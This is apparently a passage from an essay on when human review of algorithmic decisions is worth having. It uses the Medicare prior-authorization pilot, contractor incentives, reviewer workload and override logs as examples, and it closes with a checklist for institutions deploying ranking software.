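Even a fairly alert reviewer can fail to reduce the number of errors. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 45% of them but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 45 mistakes and adds 45 new ones, so the total is still 100. If the software made only 20 mistakes, the same reviewer would fix 9 and add 49. Review therefore helps most when software is often wrong or when reviewers seldom overturn correct decisions.

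Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to present evidence that the agency's planned form of review works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

### The Medicare pilot

In the Medicare pilot, a large example of such a policy, software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Requiring review only for refusals makes sense when wrongly refusing a treatment is worse than wrongly paying for one. It wouldn't work when patients are competing for a single hospital bed, because approving one patient means refusing another.

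CMS pays the contractors a share of the money their refusals save. It audits their decisions and pays nothing for refusals that patients successfully appeal. But EFF found that a low quality score cuts a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a contractor earns $100 per refusal and makes 900 justified ones, for $90,000. If it added 50 unjustified refusals and received a 10% penalty, its pay would fall to $85,500, but if it added 200 and received the same penalty, its pay would rise to $99,000. Unless CMS uses its power to expel the contractor, a penalty of this size deters a few unjustified refusals better than it deters many.

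Officials argue that the pilot protects patients as well as public money, because unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. CMS cites a study that linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. CMS also notes that an earlier approval scheme for non-emergency ambulance trips didn't increase hospital stays or deaths.

Patients and doctors give a different account. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he didn't learn until his first trip that he needed approval. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with severe back pain, was refused three times and was outraged to learn that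 AI had made the decision. CMS's rules require a clinician to review each refusal, so either the contractor broke the rules or a clinician did review Magnuson's case and nobody made that clear to him.

CMS's records support many of the complaints about delays. Contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that CMS sent warnings to four of the six contractors between January and March, including one that had sent no decision letters. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that such problems show the need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

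The pilot has reduced treatment. In its first six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than researchers expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers can't yet tell how much of the missing care was necessary, so it is unclear whether patients are worse off.

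It is also unclear how well the required review works, because CMS doesn't appear to have published how long reviewers spend on each case or how often they overrule the software.

### When review is worth having

People sometimes catch errors that software can't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a fault made the program show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when overriding the program required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

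A reviewer should see facts that the software didn't use, as well as its recommendation and reasons. Ideally, the reviewer should record a first opinion before seeing the recommendation.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. A regulator can check for this problem by comparing the caseload with the number of reviewers. Two contractors in the Medicare pilot refused over 20,000 requests in three months. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or at least ten clinicians working full-time for those three months.

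Reviewers need the authority to change the software's result, and their employer should not gain when they agree with it. A British surgeon who can only accept or refuse a liver isn't really reviewing the ranking. In the Medicare pilot, the reviewers work for companies that earn money from refusals of coverage.

A record of overrides helps show whether human review works. It should include the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reasons, the time spent, and what happened to the patient. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the software may be accurate or the reviewers may be approving its recommendations without checking them. A hospital can test the reviewers by inserting invented cases with deliberate errors, much as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons.

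### A checklist

Before an institution lets software rank people for life-saving help or put them in danger, it should be able to show that:

1. people whom the rule could hurt had a say before it was final, with forecasts of its effects on each group;
2. the public can read the target variable, weights and thresholds, and patients can calculate their own scores;
3. testers changed one fact at a time, compared groups at equal scores, and had the power to delay the launch;
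4. every change to the software or its use goes through the same tests;
5. someone monitors results by group and can suspend the software if a gap exceeds a limit set in advance;
6. permission to use the software expires on a fixed date, with a substitute rule ready;
7. patients can see and correct their data, and can appeal before it is too late for treatment;
8. reviewers have enough time, independent information and authority, and a log of overrides shows that they catch planted errors.

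Some decisions shouldn't go to software even if the institution can meet most of these conditions. Narayanan and colleagues argue that institutions should often reject predictive software for decisions about people. Their argument is weaker for donated organs, where somebody has to produce a ranking quickly and an unguided committee may do worse. It is strong in any of these situations:

- the purpose is to exclude or harm the people being ranked, because greater accuracy would then make the system more dangerous;
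- nobody can measure the thing that matters, or a reasonable substitute for it, as when a commander must judge whether an attack is proportionate;
- the institution can't explain the rule to the people it affects, or won't;
- mistakes would be irreversible and too fast for anyone to stop, and no test has shown that the software makes fewer of them than people do;
- there are few enough cases for people to decide each one carefully under a published rule.
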